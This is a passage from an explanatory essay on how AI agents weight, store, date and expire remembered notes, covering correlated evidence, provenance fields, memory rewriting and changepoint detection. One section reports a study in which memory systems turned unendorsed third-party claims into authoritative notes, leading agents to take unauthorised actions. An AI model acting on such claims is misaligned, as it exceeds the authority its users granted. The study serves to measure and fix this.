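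$$1.5A - 0.5B = (1.2 - 0.2)\times\text{new} + (0.3 - 0.3)\times\text{old} = \text{new}$$

and indeed 1.5 × 14 − 0.5 × 12 is 15. Group B contains more of the old state, so subtracting some of it removes the old state from group A's report.

The main theorem extends this to large random networks in which each person belongs to one of a few types, and two people's types determine how likely they are to be linked. It requires signal diversity, meaning that everyone can have neighbours with at least two different levels of signal precision. Almost all large networks of this kind then have an equilibrium in which everyone's error variance about the previous period's state is at most a constant divided by the number of people. No method could make this variance shrink at a faster rate.

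Without signal diversity the results are much worse. If all signals are equally precise and the neighbours of any one person all see the same people, everyone's error about the previous state stays above some fixed level no matter how large the network becomes. In other networks the error may still vanish, but for a sizeable share of people it does so more slowly than with diverse signals. Making one person's signal worse can even help everyone, because the others can then subtract that person's estimate. The information itself is not missing, since a planner who set everybody's weights could bring the error close to zero. (Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz had already found the equilibrium inefficient for a random walk in a network where everyone sees everyone.)

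These theorems concern very large networks. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak's *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State Online Appendix* examines smaller ones by computing equilibria for the social networks of 43 Indian villages, which average 212 people and 19 links per person. When all signals had a variance of 2, the average error variance about the previous state was 0.555. It fell to 0.470 when half the villagers' signals had a variance of 3 and the other half 1.5, which keeps the total information the same. Smaller differences in precision helped very little.

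### Ignoring the correlations

The paper also considers naive people, who treat each neighbour's estimate as if it were only that neighbour's private signal. They see many apparently independent reports and conclude they know the previous state almost perfectly.

The build-time example gives an idea of the cost. Suppose a very large number of agents each measure one build a week, again with a drift variance of 0.1 and a measurement error variance of 1, and each of them reads all the estimates saved the week before. Solving the model for this case gives the following error variances:

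| What each agent does | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Works alone with the best gain | 0.27 |
| Reads the others' estimates and allows for their correlation | 0.21 |
| Reads the others' estimates and treats them as independent | 0.48 |
| Knows last week's true build time exactly | 0.09 |

Agents that treat the others' notes as independent do worse than if they had never read them. They give their own new build a weight of only 0.09, so old builds lose little influence as they pass from one estimate to the next. Even agents that use the correct weights gain little from each other, because all the estimates contain the same mixture of old and new. If some agents had measurements of a different precision, the error variance could come close to 0.09.

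Dasaratha and colleagues prove that if everybody puts some weight on other people's estimates and nobody subtracts any estimate by giving it a negative weight, no one's error about the previous state can vanish, however large the network is. They also show that if everyone's weights are positive, everyone would become more accurate if they all relied a little more on their own signals than seems best for each of them individually. Their estimates would be less correlated and so more useful to others. Agents that share a memory have the same reason to give more weight to their own new measurements.

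### Subtraction when there are only a few notes

An agent searching its own memory may have only one weekly summary and one older overview, unlike someone following hundreds of media outlets. Subtraction removes the old state that the two notes share, but it amplifies errors they do not share. If each note has an independent error of about one minute, the combination 1.5A − 0.5B has an error of √(1.5² + 0.5²), or 1.58 minutes. Averaging the notes would reduce the independent error to 0.71 minutes.

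The media example shows how many notes it takes before subtraction is worthwhile. The weights of 0.8 and 0.4 are right for outlets whose signals have error variances of 0.25 and 1.5, when one step of the state has a variance of 1. With those figures, the error variances about the new state are:

| Outlets in each group | Plain average | Group A alone | 1.5A − 0.5B | Best weight for group B | Error variance with the best weights |
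|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.200 | 0.420 | 0.14 | 0.189 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.120 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.120 |
| 10 | 0.170 | 0.056 | 0.042 | −0.32 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.161 | 0.042 | 0.004 | −0.48 | 0.004 |

With one outlet in each group, subtracting gives more than twice the error variance of using group A alone, and the best weight for group B is positive. That weight becomes negative only with at least three outlets per group, and the full subtraction beats group A alone only with at least seven. An agent with one note of each kind should therefore usually prefer the note with more new evidence and give the other little weight.

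The model also assumes that people know the covariances. In the earlier example with notes of 12 and 15 minutes, the weights of 1.33 and −0.33 reduce the error variance only from 1 to 0.93 if the covariance really is 1.2. The same weights raise it to 1.11 if the covariance is 1.0, and to 1.56 if it is 0.5. They give a lower error variance than the 12-minute note alone only if the covariance is above 1.125, so even a modest overestimate of the covariance can make combining the notes worse than using that note alone.

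Physicists who combine measurements share this worry. Valassi and Chierici give an example where results of 99 ± 4 and 101 ± 8, with a correlation of 0.875, combine to 98 ± 3.16. They warn that assuming the highest possible correlation is not cautious in such cases. Once weights are negative, a higher assumed correlation makes the combined result look more precise, as in the bottom rows of the first table. *Combining parameter values or p-values* (2017) suggests that combining highly correlated values may not be sensible at all.

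An agent could estimate the weights from past cases in which it later learned the true value. According to Radchenko and colleagues, if the estimation errors are independent of the forecasts, estimating the weights adds an error equal to the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. For the 12- and 15-minute notes, the added error is about 0.93 divided by the number of past cases. The agent would need about 14 past cases before the estimated weights beat the 12-minute note alone, and many more to get most of the benefit of combining the notes.

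For this reason most forecasters don't use negative weights. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) reports that most combination methods restrict weights to between zero and one. That may be too strict where long records exist. Radchenko and colleagues combined forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters and used past data to set how negative a weight could be. In many cases the best limit differed from zero, and relaxing it even slightly could improve the forecasts by more than 10%. But an agent's notes about a project usually lack the survey's long history of forecasts and outcomes.

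### Repeated evidence in written notes

An agent can't compute 1.5A − 0.5B when A and B are sentences. Reasoning about where each note's information came from is about as close as it can get to subtracting the old information. Suppose three notes name Ben as the project lead, all copied from a staff directory in January, and one note from yesterday's meeting names Ana. The three copies count as one piece of evidence. If the person who named Ana had also seen the directory, the disagreement suggests they knew something newer.

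Notes from a common source may only partly repeat each other, so the agent also has to judge how much each one adds. If the errors in k numerical notes all have the same variance and the same correlation ρ between each pair, the notes together are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten notes with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent notes, and adding more can't raise the total above 2.

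In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested whether language models make this adjustment. Their prompts described a hidden yes-or-no fact and six reports about it, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being correct. The dependence between reports from the same source ranged from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (identical reports). The prompts gave all the parameters, so each case had an exact answer. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports when the dependence is 0, 1.7 when it is 0.3, 1.3 when it is 0.6, and one when it is 1.

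Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreeing reports at every level of dependence and treated three identical reports as roughly 2.9 independent ones. GPT-6 Luna often repeated the probability it had received before any reports.

A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. This helped Haiku when the reports were identical but hurt it when their errors were independent. With independent errors, the instruction also raised the expected squared error of Opus and Sol by about a third, because it made them ignore real evidence. A milder note, which asked the models to avoid both over- and under-counting, did almost no harm but helped little.

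Real memories seldom come with exact figures for how dependent the notes are. Given full figures, Opus and Sol both matched the exact answer in all 998 cases. In an additional test, Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, and Opus came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435. Both still gave less weight to more dependent reports, though less precisely. The better models can evidently do the calculation, so their main difficulty is knowing which notes share a source.

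Merging notes can easily lose the record of how much evidence supports them. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a deployed memory system that merged similar lessons and ranked them by how many experiences supported each one. An early version of the merging step silently deleted these counts. The first version of the counting code also counted an experience twice whenever the language model listed it twice in one merge. The system now compares the total support before and after every merge.

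*MEMOIR* (2026) avoids inflated counts by giving a merged note the highest importance score among its sources instead of the sum. This is safe if the sources were copies of one another, but it discards real support if they were independent. *MemoryLACE* (2026) labels a new note as repeating, replacing or contradicting an old one, and records where each came from. This record also helps when several agents write to the same memory. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), three agents that use the same model family, documents or tools may provide much less independent information than their three messages appear to.

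None of these systems subtracts old evidence, and the rules that Shao and colleagues compared only count, deduplicate or discount it. Literature searches on double counting by language models and on the provenance of agents' notes found no trial of negative weights, but neither search was specifically for such trials. The case for using negative weights in an agent's memory therefore rests on theory and results from economic forecasting.

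When an agent doesn't know how much two numerical notes overlap, it can limit its worst-case error by using only the more accurate one. Of all fixed weights, this choice has the smallest error variance when the errors are perfectly correlated in whichever direction increases the variance most. It also means the agent never counts the same build twice, but if the 12- and 15-minute notes are independent, its error variance is 1 when combining them could have reduced it to 0.67.

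## What to store so that old information can be separated later

An agent has trouble removing old information from a note because the note doesn't show how much of it is old. It can avoid this by saving the old and new parts separately. *Social Learning in a Changing World* (Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz, 2011) shows how much one extra saved number can help.

As in the model of Dasaratha and colleagues, agents measure a drifting state in each round and see their neighbours' estimates from the previous round, but not the measurements behind them. The paper compares three rules. With fixed weights, an agent uses the same non-negative weights in every round for its new measurement and each neighbour's estimate. With best response, it recalculates the weights in every round to minimise its own error variance. With penultimate prediction, it first estimates the previous round's state without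 its new measurement. It saves this estimate for the next round and also combines it with the new measurement.

An agent that knew the previous round's state exactly would have the ideal accuracy. Frongillo and colleagues prove that no fixed weights come close to it, however large the group, because every estimate contains some of the state from two rounds ago and non-negative weights can't subtract it. When drift and measurement error both have a variance of 1, the ideal error variance is 0.5. In a very large group where everyone sees everyone, best response gives an error variance of 0.555 and the best equal fixed weights give 0.550. Best response is slightly worse because it leaves the estimates more correlated.

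Penultimate prediction reaches the ideal in such a group. Since everyone sees the same estimates, all the agents carry the same extra number. Suppose that number was 12 minutes in the last round, and a neighbour with a gain of 0.25 reported 12.5. The neighbour moved a quarter of the way from 12 towards its new measurement, so the measurement must have been 14. An agent can recover everyone's measurements this way and use them as if it had seen them directly. The result is the best linear estimate from all the earlier measurements and the agent's own new one. Unlike negative weights, this method doesn't need some neighbours to be less precise than others.

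In the build-time example, even a very large group using best response only reduces the error variance to 0.21. With penultimate prediction, two agents reduce it to 0.22 and ten reduce it to 0.14, and it approaches 0.09 as the group grows.

These results assume that the agents know all the variances and that every agent sees every other agent. For other networks, the paper does not prove that one extra number is enough. If an agent can write its own notes, it is easier to save each measurement next to the running estimate. Nobody then has to reconstruct anything, and the agent can compute a new summary from the measurements instead of averaging the old summary with earlier ones.

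A lone agent with the right gain doesn't benefit from storing past measurements, because its running estimate and error variance already contain everything useful from them. But it needs them if it later finds a mistake. Suppose it has long used a gain of 0.05 and then learns that the best gain is 0.27. With the old build logs, it can recompute its estimate and reduce the error variance from 0.95 to 0.27 at once. With only the running estimate, its error variance would still be 0.32 after three more builds. It also couldn't remove the effect of a build that turned out to have run on the wrong machine.

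### What repeated rewriting does to notes

Many memory systems for language-model agents keep no such record. After every task the model rewrites its stored lessons, so each version builds on the last. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with puzzles in which the solver has to infer from examples how to transform a coloured grid. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received 400 puzzles one at a time, with correct solutions, and updated its memory after each. It then tried 50 new puzzles of the same kinds. Its accuracy depended on what it could do to its memory:

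| What the memory allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory at all | 38.6% |
| Adding, deleting and rewriting lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adding lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adding and deleting lessons, but not rewriting them | 64.0% |
| Only adding lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeping the solved puzzles themselves | 76.6% |

Forbidding rewrites while still allowing deletions raised accuracy by 21 points. Hiding the earlier lessons while the model wrote new ones raised it by 20, but did not help when the model processed eight puzzles per update. The three lesson-writing variants without rewriting have no error bars, and results with full rewriting had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. The gap between full rewriting and the raw puzzles is far larger than 6.8 points.

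Rewriting memory also hurt accuracy on puzzles the model could already solve. GPT-5.4 solved 19 puzzles without memory, but after ten rounds of updating its memory with their correct solutions, it solved only 10 of them. When it wrote its lessons from the whole set in one pass, it solved 18. Zhang and colleagues chose these puzzles because the model had solved them, so it would probably have failed some on a second try anyway. Over ten repeats, the gap was smaller, with 55.8% accuracy after repeated updates and 70.0% after a single pass. On a broader set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

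In another experiment, the model could keep a raw record, delete an entry, or combine several records into a lesson at each step. It soon filled its raw store, which had room for 50 or 100 records, and wrote few lessons. It did almost as well with only the raw records as with both stores, but with only the lessons it did no better than without memory.

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that agents with this choice were twice as accurate as agents that had to consolidate, but their ten-run averages don't support that. Agents with the choice scored higher with one puzzle per update (49.0% versus 43.2%) but lower with eight (39.8% versus 47.8%). The evidence for keeping raw records is therefore stronger than the evidence for letting the agent decide.

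More capable models had the same problem when they managed their memory through a programming agent that could freely inspect and revise it. GPT-5.5 started at 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%.

The rules of these puzzles never changed, so outdated notes caused none of the loss. For facts about people, *KV-LTM* (2026) cites a controlled test that varied only the form of the stored text. On two sets of questions about long conversations, a system that stored the original wording answered 43.9% and 67.4% correctly. The same system answered 28.0% and 45.4% correctly when it stored notes extracted by a language model.

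### Records that keep growing

If an agent keeps everything, its raw history grows without limit, and Zhang and colleagues expect that agents will eventually have to compress their histories. With eight puzzles per update, the model that could not see its earlier lessons accumulated nearly five times as many entries as the one that could, and its memory outgrew the context window.

An agent can store much more than fits in the context window. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) put short lessons in the prompt and link each one to a file with the unaltered record behind it. The agent opens the file when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt. Across eight sets of tasks, this system scored 90.2 on average, compared with 87.0 for the same lessons without the files and 79.5 without memory. It failed 4.5% of the tasks that the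 agent could solve without memory, compared with 6.5% for the lessons alone. However, the prompt still grows with the memory because it includes every lesson.

*MemFit* (2026) uses summaries as an index. Each summary lists the identifiers of the conversation turns it describes, and the system searches the summaries and the turns together. It never merges, rewrites or deletes a stored turn.

When a fact has changed several times, all its versions in a large store of raw records are equally relevant to a question, so sorting them by relevance doesn't show which is newest (*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, 2026). A merged note contains only the newest version. Raw records can also be hard to find again. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), agents had to recover from a correction to an earlier result. They succeeded in 97% of cases with a short note that preserved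 the original figures, but in less than 10% when they had to search the raw history.

When an agent compresses old records, it should keep the figures it would need to redo the calculation. For example, it can store a month of build times as the number of builds, their mean and their variance, which is three numbers no matter how many builds there were. The agent can no longer distinguish the first week of March from the last, but it can still give March less weight than April, or drop March entirely after a change of server.

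### What to write in a note

Suppose an agent summarises a month of build logs as "Builds take about 12 minutes." In June it copies this sentence into a project overview. A reader in July will take the figure to be a month old, although the evidence is from March. A better note has separate fields:

| Field | Content | What the agent can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 20 builds took 12.4 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 | Calculating how precise the average is |
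| When the fact held | 2 to 27 March 2026 | Discounting by the age of the evidence |
| End of validity, if known | 1 May 2026, when the team moves to a new server | Not using the figure after the move |
| When the agent wrote the note | 30 March 2026 | Finding out what it could have known at the time |
| Source | The build server's log | Judging reliability, and spotting notes that share a source |
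| Derived from | Notes 101 to 120 | Recomputing the average, and not counting a build twice |

Many facts have no known end date, and the agent should leave that field empty for them. When the user does mention one, recording it takes almost no effort. If ChatGPT's note about the trip to Singapore had included the date of the flight home, the system could have ignored the note when the user later asked for take-out in California.

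Memory systems lose the source of a claim particularly often. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of memory writer on pairs of conversations that contained the same claim. In one conversation the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from a source the user had not endorsed, such as a third-party report. Both conversations can produce the note "The user lives in Seattle", but only the user's own statement should allow an agent to change their profile. The study paired each writer with seven language models, and 48 of the 49 combinations turned at least some unendorsed claims into notes that implied more authority than the source had. The remaining combination saved none of the unendorsed claims.

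In an end-to-end test, from conversation to action, agents took unauthorised actions in 16.9% of the cases where the user had not endorsed the claim. When the system saved a label based on the source with each note, the rate fell to zero, and the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. A model that reads only the note's text cannot restore a missing label, so the system must save the label when it writes the note.

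### Separate times for events and records

Temporal knowledge graphs already store most of these fields. A knowledge graph represents people, places and companies as nodes, and facts as edges between them, such as "works at" between Bob and Acme. A temporal knowledge graph also dates the edges. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial memory service of this type. The service keeps the original messages and stores links in both directions between each extracted fact and the messages it came from.

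Each fact has four dates. In Zep's example of a marriage, these are the dates of the wedding and the divorce, and the dates on which the system learned of each. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) calls the first pair valid time and the second transaction time. If a user divorced in March but only mentions it in June, the graph can show that the marriage ended in March and that the assistant still listed it as current in April. A memory with only one date per note would lose one of these two facts.

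When a new fact contradicts an older one about the same period, Zep uses a language model to detect the conflict and enters the new fact's start date as the old fact's end date. Keeping the old fact in the graph is safer than overwriting it, but the dates are only as accurate as the messages they come from. According to Zep's documentation page *Facts*, if someone writes on 15 May that Bob started at Acme a week ago, the system dates the fact to 8 May. If the message says only that Bob works at Acme, the start date defaults to 15 May, even if Bob has been there for ten years. An agent that uses such dates to estimate how long jobs last will underestimate.

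A system that always trusts the most recently recorded fact can also restore an outdated one when it rereads an old document. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tested this on 130 cases in which a value changed from A to B and the memory then received the old statement of A again. A temporal memory without safeguards answered 10.8% correctly. A rule against reinstating retired values raised this to 97.7%, but it would also reject a correct update if a user really moved back to Seattle. To distinguish the two cases, the agent needs the date of the source itself, because a page written in January is not evidence of a move in June, even if the agent reads it in July.

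Storing the right fields does not guarantee that the system uses them. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time when it searches the graph. *MoM* (2026) tested Graphiti, the software Zep runs on, with conversations that give a location, replace it by mistake, and later retract the replacement without repeating the original. Graphiti still had the original location in every case, marked as no longer valid, but the agent never recovered it. The system stored the retraction as another fact and had no way to make an invalidated fact valid again.

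## Facts that change all at once

A gain of 0.27 suits a build time that drifts by seconds from one build to the next. Suppose the team adds a security scan to every build, and the typical time jumps from 12 minutes to 22. Each update removes only 27% of the remaining error, so the estimate is still about 2.1 minutes too low after five builds and 0.8 too low after eight. An agent that recognised the jump could reset by discarding the old estimate and starting again from the newest build. Its error would then fall from ten minutes to about one, the usual error of a single measurement.

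The agent needs a gain that is low most of the time and high just after a jump, because a permanently high gain makes its estimates less accurate in quiet periods. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) gives the example of a share whose average price jumps from $10 to $20, while daily prices vary around the average with a variance of 1. With a gain of 0.2, the forecast still lags the new average by more than a dollar after ten days. With a gain of 0.8, the lag is down to 40 cents after two days, but the error variance in quiet periods is six times as large as with a gain of 0.2.

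### The surprise test

To notice a jump, the agent can divide the gap between the observation and its prediction by the typical size of such gaps:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{|\text{observation} - \text{prediction}|}{\sqrt{P + R}}$$

P and R are the error variances of the old estimate and of a measurement, as in the Kalman gain. In the build-time example they are 0.37 and 1, so the typical gap is 1.17 minutes and a gap of ten minutes scores 8.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a score above 3 occurs by chance about once in 370 builds, or seven years of weekly builds. After ten weeks without a log, the old estimate is less certain, so the same gap scores only 6.6.

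A jump of two minutes scores 1.7, so the test will usually miss it. Missing it does little harm, because the ordinary gain of 0.27 reduces the error to 0.4 minutes after five builds.

The agent doesn't need a sharp threshold. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, a study of how people learn, uses a model that calculates the probability of a jump after each observation:

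$$p = \frac{H u}{H u + (1-H)\, n}$$

H is the probability of a jump before any one observation. The densities u and n measure how likely a value near the observed one is after a jump and without one. The gain then becomes p + (1 − p)K, where K is the ordinary gain. Suppose one build in 50 follows a jump, and that after a jump any build time between 0 and 60 minutes is equally likely:

| Gap (minutes) | Surprise | Probability of a jump | Gain |
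|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.004 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gain hardly moves for gaps of up to three minutes and is close to a full reset at five.

### One strange observation

This formula treats every build as either ordinary or the start of a new level. A network failure that makes a single build take 22 minutes is neither, but it gets the same score as the security scan. An agent that resets after the failure will discard history that still applies and estimate 22 minutes for the next build, which will take 12 again.

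Suppose jumps and one-off failures each affect 2% of builds and produce the same range of times. After one build of 22 minutes, the two explanations are equally likely. If the next build also takes about 22 minutes, the odds in favour of a jump rise to roughly 400 to 1, because the alternative requires two rare events in a row. If it takes 12 minutes instead, the odds favour a one-off failure about as strongly.

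If the build time has jumped, the agent's estimate stays ten minutes too low while it waits for that second build. The wait is a week with weekly builds, but only 22 minutes if the agent can run the build again at once. While both explanations are equally likely, an estimate of 17 minutes has the smallest expected squared error, at about 25 compared with 50 for either 12 or 22. But hardly any build will take 17 minutes, so if the agent has to set a time limit for the build, it does better to remember both values and choose a limit above 22. Whenever the agent resets its estimate, it should save the old one so that it can return to it.

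### Keeping several possible change dates

In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) turned this approach of holding several explanations open into a general method. The agent continually updates a probability for each possible run length, which is the time since the last change. For each run length, it also keeps a separate estimate based only on the observations since that change.

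When a new observation arrives, the agent multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability that the matching estimate gave to that observation. It also allows for a change just before the observation, using the hazard function, which gives the chance that a run ends at a given age. Then it rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Its forecast is the average of the separate forecasts, weighted by these probabilities.

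Suppose an agent is sure the build time has been constant for ten builds, which averaged 12 minutes, and the assumptions about jumps and measurement errors are the same as before. The next build takes 16 minutes. The probability that the old run continues drops to 44%, the probability that a new one has started is 56%, and the forecast is 14.4 minutes. If the following build also takes 16 minutes, the probability of the new run rises above 99%. If it takes 12, the probability of the old run recovers to 98%, and its estimate still uses the ten earlier builds because the agent never had to decide whether to reset.

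The method depends on an accurate model of the data. If the model assumes normally distributed errors, a single 40-minute build pushes the probability of the old run so close to zero that it can't recover. Adams and MacKay keep the change-point calculation separate from the data model, so an agent can use a model that expects occasional failures, although the calculation may then need approximations. They assume that the state is constant between changes. If a build time both drifts and jumps, the agent can run a Kalman filter for each run length instead of taking an average.

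In one of their demonstrations, which used magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well, the most likely run length fell to zero where the readings changed abruptly. The number of run lengths to track grows with the data, but the agent can drop the least likely ones once their combined probability is below, say, one in 10,000.

Wilson and colleagues simplify the method further by replacing the many run lengths with a few running estimates, each with its own fixed gain. The method gives more weight to the estimates that predict better. *Correction* (Wilson, Nassar and colleagues, 2018) fixes an error in the original calculations. After the correction, adding a second estimate still improved accuracy substantially, while a third added little. An agent can therefore handle many jumps by keeping one slow and one fast average of the same quantity.

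### When a single exponential average is enough

When changes are frequent, even a single exponential average comes close to the best possible prediction. Yu and Cohen (2008), in *Sequential effects*, analysed a series of yes-or-no events in which the probability of a "yes" stays the same from one event to the next with probability α and otherwise takes a new random value. The best possible prediction was close to an exponential average of past events with a discount factor of about two thirds of α. The match was good at α = 0.77, which means a change about every four events, and better at lower values of α.

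A discounted average that follows the two-thirds rule becomes less accurate as changes become rare. The rule keeps the discount factor from exceeding 0.67, so the average uses the equivalent of at most about five events, which is far too few when the probability hardly ever changes. In the build-time example, where α is 0.98, an agent has more to gain from tracking possible change dates.

### Facts with no values in between

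An agent cannot move its estimate 27% of the way from one employer to another. For a fact of this kind, the weight of a note becomes the probability that the note is still true. If the note was right when written and the fact changes at a constant rate, this probability is

$$e^{-\text{change rate} \times \text{age}}$$

where the change rate is the probability per unit of time that the fact stops being true. With a rate of 0.2 a year, an 18-month-old note about somebody's employer is still true with probability e^(−0.3), or 0.74.

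The formula looks like exponential discounting, but the remaining 0.26 is spread over all the other employers the person might have now, rather than assigned to a particular newer one. The old employer therefore remains the best single guess long after its probability drops below one half, at about three and a half years. As with a random walk, the estimate stays the same while the agent's confidence in it falls.

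New evidence changes the probability through the odds. Suppose the user asks for help with setting up a new work laptop, and that such a request is five times likelier from someone who has changed jobs. The odds of a change were 0.26 to 0.74, or 0.35. Multiplying them by five gives 1.75, which is a probability of 0.64. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise it to 0.90. (The hard part is noticing that a remark is a cue at all.)

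If the user refers to the employer in a stored note as their current one, the agent can measure the note's age from that day. Retrieving a note does not confirm that it is still true, but *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a decay formula that measures time since the last successful retrieval. Under this formula, an outdated note that matches many requests would always seem recent.

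Facts like these can also produce strange observations, such as notes that name employer A, then B, then A again. *When Old Facts Return* proves that no fixed rule that uses only the values and their order can distinguish a real return to A from a rereading of an old document, because both produce the same sequence. Waiting for another mention of A doesn't help as it did with the builds, because that mention may come from the same old document.

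### Where change rates come from

For some facts, official statistics give a starting value for the rate of change. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 20.6% of employees had been with their employer for a year or less in January 2026. If people join and leave jobs at a constant rate, that implies a rate of 0.23 a year, close to the 0.2 in the example. This estimate is rough because the figure includes people in their first job and misses those who stopped working.

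The share was 9.2% among workers aged 55 to 64 but 74.1% among those aged 16 to 19. By the same calculation, an 18-month-old note has a 0.87 probability of still being true for the older group and only 0.13 for the teenagers. The teenagers' figure is probably too low, because so many of them are in their first job.

Reducing confidence in every fact at the same rate can produce large errors. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent system in which confidence in each stored fact halves every 30 days by default. After 18 months, a note about someone's employer would keep about three millionths of its original confidence, even though the note would probably still be correct.

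A language model can instead assign a decay rate to each note. In *Caching for the Future*, Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the model gives every new note a perishability between 0 and 1 and a time horizon. The decay rate is the perishability divided by the horizon. If the model call fails, the system falls back on keyword rules, which give a note containing "today" a perishability of 0.9. Removing the decay cut the system's score for generalising to unseen storage times by a factor of 5.7. However, the system's advantage over others shrank with stronger language models and reversed on tasks that required merging facts. The rates are also the model's guesses, which Bhandari and colleagues did not fit to how long facts last.

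In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained models on real durations to predict how long facts last. The models' predictions were within three years of the truth for 65% of changeable facts from real search queries, compared with 11% for a method that always predicted the average. Zhang and Choi then took question-answering systems trained on data from 2018 and tested them against the correct answers for 2021, by which time nearly half of the answers had changed. In one system, multiplying the confidence in each answer by the predicted probability that the fact had not changed reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 26.5 to 13.1 percentage points. Lowering all of that system's confidence scores equally, by the same total amount, reduced the gap only to 18.0 points, so part of the improvement came from making a separate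 prediction for each fact.

An agent with enough records can estimate rates itself by dividing the number of changes by the total time observed. If it has followed the employers of 30 people for a combined 50 years and seen ten changes, the rate is 0.2 a year, with a standard error of about 0.06. The total has to include the years observed for people who never changed jobs, or the rate will be too high. A single person's history is rarely enough, since someone who changes jobs every five years provides only two changes in a decade.

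*Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) extends this method by grouping facts that behave alike and using each group's rate for new entries. In text from 107 Wikipedia articles, the median lifetime was 43 days for opening sentences and ten years for infobox fields. These figures measure how long the text lasted, though, and an editor can reword a sentence even when the underlying fact hasn't changed.

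### When the change rate varies

The exponential formula assumes that a fact is equally likely to change at any age, which is not true of jobs. Farber, in *Mobility and stability*, lists it as a central fact of labour markets that most new jobs end early and that a job becomes less likely to end the longer it has lasted. US statistics fit this pattern. At a constant rate of 0.23 a year, half of all employees would have been in their job for less than three years, but the actual median was longer, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 4.1 years in January 2026*.

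Karhade found the same pattern in all six groups of Wikipedia text for which he fitted it and in nine of ten groups of simulated medical records. He used the Weibull distribution, in which the probability that a fact survives to age t is

$$e^{-(t/\tau)^{\kappa}}$$

The rate is constant when κ is 1, falls with age when κ is below 1, and rises with age when κ is above 1. Chemotherapy drugs were the exception, with a κ of 1.48, because courses of treatment end on a schedule.

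If the rate of change falls as a fact ages, the agent needs to know when the fact began as well as when it wrote the note. With κ = 0.5 and τ = 5 years, a job that had just started when the agent wrote the note has a 0.58 probability of still being current 18 months later. For a job that had already lasted ten years, the probability is 0.90.

Farber points out that the rate may fall because it averages over people with different rates. Suppose half of all new employees leave at a rate of 0.5 a year and the other half at 0.05. Their average rate is 0.28 at first. After five years, most of those with the higher rate have left, and the average among the rest is 0.09, although nobody's own rate has changed. An agent that already has a good estimate of one person's rate should therefore not lower it further just because that person has been in the job a long time.

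Rates can also rise when circumstances change. Zhang and Choi note that the record for the world's tallest building changes hands more often as technology advances. The agent then adds up the rate over time instead of multiplying a single rate by the note's age. If an employee's rate is 0.2 for a year and then 1.0 for the six months after a merger, the total is 0.7 and the note is still true with probability 0.50. In Bhandari and colleagues' system, a single model call adjusts the rates of all closely related notes in response to news, so the agent could apply news of a merger to everything it knows about the company.

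### Facts with a known end date

The age of a note can be almost irrelevant if the fact changes on a known date. Zhang and Choi's example is the statement that the last Summer Olympics took place in Athens, which was true for four years. With a constant rate of change of 0.25 a year, a note from September 2004 would have a 0.38 probability of still being true just before the Beijing Games opened in August 2008, when it was certainly true. A note from July 2008 would have a probability of 0.96 in September, when it was false.

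*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) considers decay by age sufficient for most short-lived agents. If a note also records an end date, the agent can use the exponential formula with a low rate until that date, in case the fact changes early, and then set the probability to zero. For a work contract, which the employer may renew, the probability should instead fall to the usual renewal rate for such contracts. If the user says only that they will move between March and May, the probability that the old address is still right falls gradually over those three months and reaches one half in mid-April.

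## Recognising that new information cancels an old note

When an agent has received no new information, it can use a change rate to estimate the probability that a note has expired. New information allows a better judgement, provided the agent recognises which notes it affects. The simplest method is a recency rule, which keeps the newest value of each fact and retires the others. In *TEPA* (2026), a system using this rule answered 89% of questions correctly on a test in which plain statements update single facts. A system that kept every statement got 58%, and one that favoured recent statements got 51%. The recency rule did better because it filed each statement under a key, a label for the attribute the statement describes, so the system could find the old statement that the new one replaced.

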